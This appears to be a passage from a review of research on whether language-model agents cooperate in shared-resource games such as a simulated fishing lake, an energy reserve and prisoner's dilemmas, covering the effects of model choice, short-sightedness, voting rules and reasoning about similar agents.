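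In the network study, groups of more than two agents learned to cooperate when they could observe each other's actions, but behaved erratically when they saw only the total of those actions. An agent needs only the total to calculate its payoff, so this suggests that cooperation depended on agents comparing themselves with one another. When one agent valued the resource much more than the other, cooperation gave way suddenly to selfish play. Users of a real service often see only how busy it is and often have unequal needs, so these findings limit how far the cooperative results apply to real services.

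Some of the remaining difference comes from the models themselves. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) describes differences in cooperation across providers and model generations. Models can also fail to cooperate because they coordinate poorly. In a stag hunt, GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 regularly failed to choose the stag.

### Resources that grow back

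Many shared resources recover if users leave enough behind, so agents must also think ahead. In *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation*, Gupta, Zhong and colleagues (2026) have language-model agents fish a simulated lake. Each agent chooses how hard to fish, must eat a fixed amount every round and dies if it runs out of food. Agents can punish one another at some loss to themselves, hear how others have fared and vote on a common rule. They do not know the formula that links their effort to later catches.

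The experimenters gave each agent an initial belief, such as the altruistic "Preserve the lake for future generations" or the selfish "Maximize your catch while the fish are abundant". The fish population grew at a rate of 0.2 in the harsh setting and 0.6 in the rich one. Under the study's growth formula, the largest catch the lake can replace each round is its capacity times a quarter of the growth rate, or 5% of capacity in the harsh setting and 15% in the rich one. Seven models played in altruistic, selfish and mixed groups, with ten runs of up to 50 rounds for each combination. A run ended when the fish population collapsed or the first agent starved.

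In the harsh setting, the larger models (Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4o) lasted longer with altruistic beliefs. The smaller models collapsed early whatever their beliefs. In the rich setting, the smaller models often lasted longer with selfish beliefs, because some altruistic groups fished too little and starved even though the lake had enough fish to feed them. Altruists make the same mistake in the pool game when they request less than the efficient amount.

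The choice of model mattered more than the agents' initial beliefs. In the rich setting, differences between models explained 28% of the variation in survival time, while the mix of altruistic and selfish beliefs explained 2%. DeepSeek-R1 often reached the 50-round limit, especially when its agents started with selfish beliefs, because it kept adjusting its effort. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 settled on cautious rules and usually lasted about 30 rounds. With ten runs per combination, the experiment could easily have missed smaller effects of altruism.

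Gupta and colleagues also tested groups without voting on a rule, without learning from others' results, or without both. Groups with neither ability survived 16 rounds on average. Those that could only learn from others lasted about 18, and those that could only vote lasted 27. Selfish groups that could only vote lasted 38. A shared rule worked better without information about successful neighbours, possibly because that information encouraged agents to copy those who were overfishing.

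In a study of a shared energy reserve, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues showed that agents can overuse a resource because they are short-sighted rather than selfish. Four copies of one model (GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini-3.1-flash-lite or Grok-4.3) drew on the reserve and could not communicate. The researchers varied how fast the reserve recovered. All three models preserved it when the group's demand did not exceed the most it could replace in a round. When demand was 20% above that level, the agents' early requests averaged 1.21 times what the reserve could replace, and by rounds 5 to 7 the reserve had fallen below the level at which it recovers fastest.

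The agents could have avoided this. In calculations where each round counts for 95% as much as the one before, the reserve lasts both under the plan that is best for the whole group and when each agent looks after only its own supply. Patient selfish agents would therefore have done better than these agents, whose behaviour looked more like that of selfish agents who care little about later rounds. Greater concern for others might not have helped much, since an altruist that ignores the future would also overlook the harm that today's withdrawals do to its partners tomorrow.

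Samoylenko tried a different remedy in a commons modelled on agents that share limited computing resources. Samoylenko instructed some agents to maximise their payoff and others to follow Kantian reasoning by considering what would happen if everyone followed the same rule. The agents could reproduce Kantian reasoning to some extent, and the results suggest that it may be useful in practice. The results also depended on how the prompt described the Kantian agent, and in some cases weaker models appeared to do better than stronger ones.

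### Cooperation between agents that expect to act alike

Agents may also cooperate because they expect others to reason as they do. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) builds on this idea to introduce a solution concept called embedded equilibrium. A player's own choice can be evidence about what similar players will choose, unlike in a Nash equilibrium. Each player's strategy is the best one for that player, given the true similarities between players. A "subjective" version instead uses each player's beliefs about those similarities, which may be wrong.

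In one version of the prisoner's dilemma, two agents get 3 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. An agent that believes its partner will make the same choice as itself with probability r expects 3r from cooperating and r + 5(1 − r), or 5 − 4r, from defecting. Cooperation is better when r is above 5/7, or about 71%. Two exact copies have r = 1 and cooperate, although neither cares about the other. If the agent instead treats its partner's choice as independent of its own, defection is always better.

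This way of deciding is called evidential decision theory. An agent picks the action that would be the best news about the world. Critics object, as critics of Kantian reasoning do, that an agent should consider only what its choice causes. Meulemans and colleagues reply in the 2025 paper that agents that are part of the world they predict should use what their own decisions reveal about similar agents. They prove that their idealised agents come close to a subjective embedded equilibrium if the possibilities the agents initially consider include the true one.

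In later experiments with stylised social dilemmas, Meulemans, Wołczyk and colleagues found that foundation-model agents that planned optimally settled into stable cooperation, where classical theory predicts mutual defection (*A game theory for foundation models shows new paths to rational cooperation*, 2026). They suggest that each agent infers from behaviour whether its partner is similar, then treats its own decision to cooperate as a sign that the partner will too.

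Similarity would also change the outcome in the pool of computing time. This example is derived from the pool's payoffs, not taken from either paper. Three selfish agents that are certain they will all make the same request would each request 2, the value of x that maximises x(12 − 3x), and earn 12 each. Three altruists with the same expectation would also request 2, because the other two users gain most when everyone requests that amount. They no longer leave the pool idle, because each expects that if it requests nothing, the others will too. When agents in a game with symmetric payoffs are certain they will act alike, they make the same choice whether they are selfish or altruistic.

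Similarity does not guarantee this kind of reasoning. The single dilemmas in CoopEval included matches between copies of the same model, and recent models still defected. Those agents had one move and were told to maximise their own points, while the agents in the later experiments planned ahead and could learn about their partners. The CoopEval agents may have lacked the information about their partners that they needed to cooperate. Tewolde's *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure* cites a preprint whose title states that signals of similarity can induce cooperation. Agents that cooperate because they are similar might still exploit agents built on a different model, and a shared service is likely to have agents built on different models.
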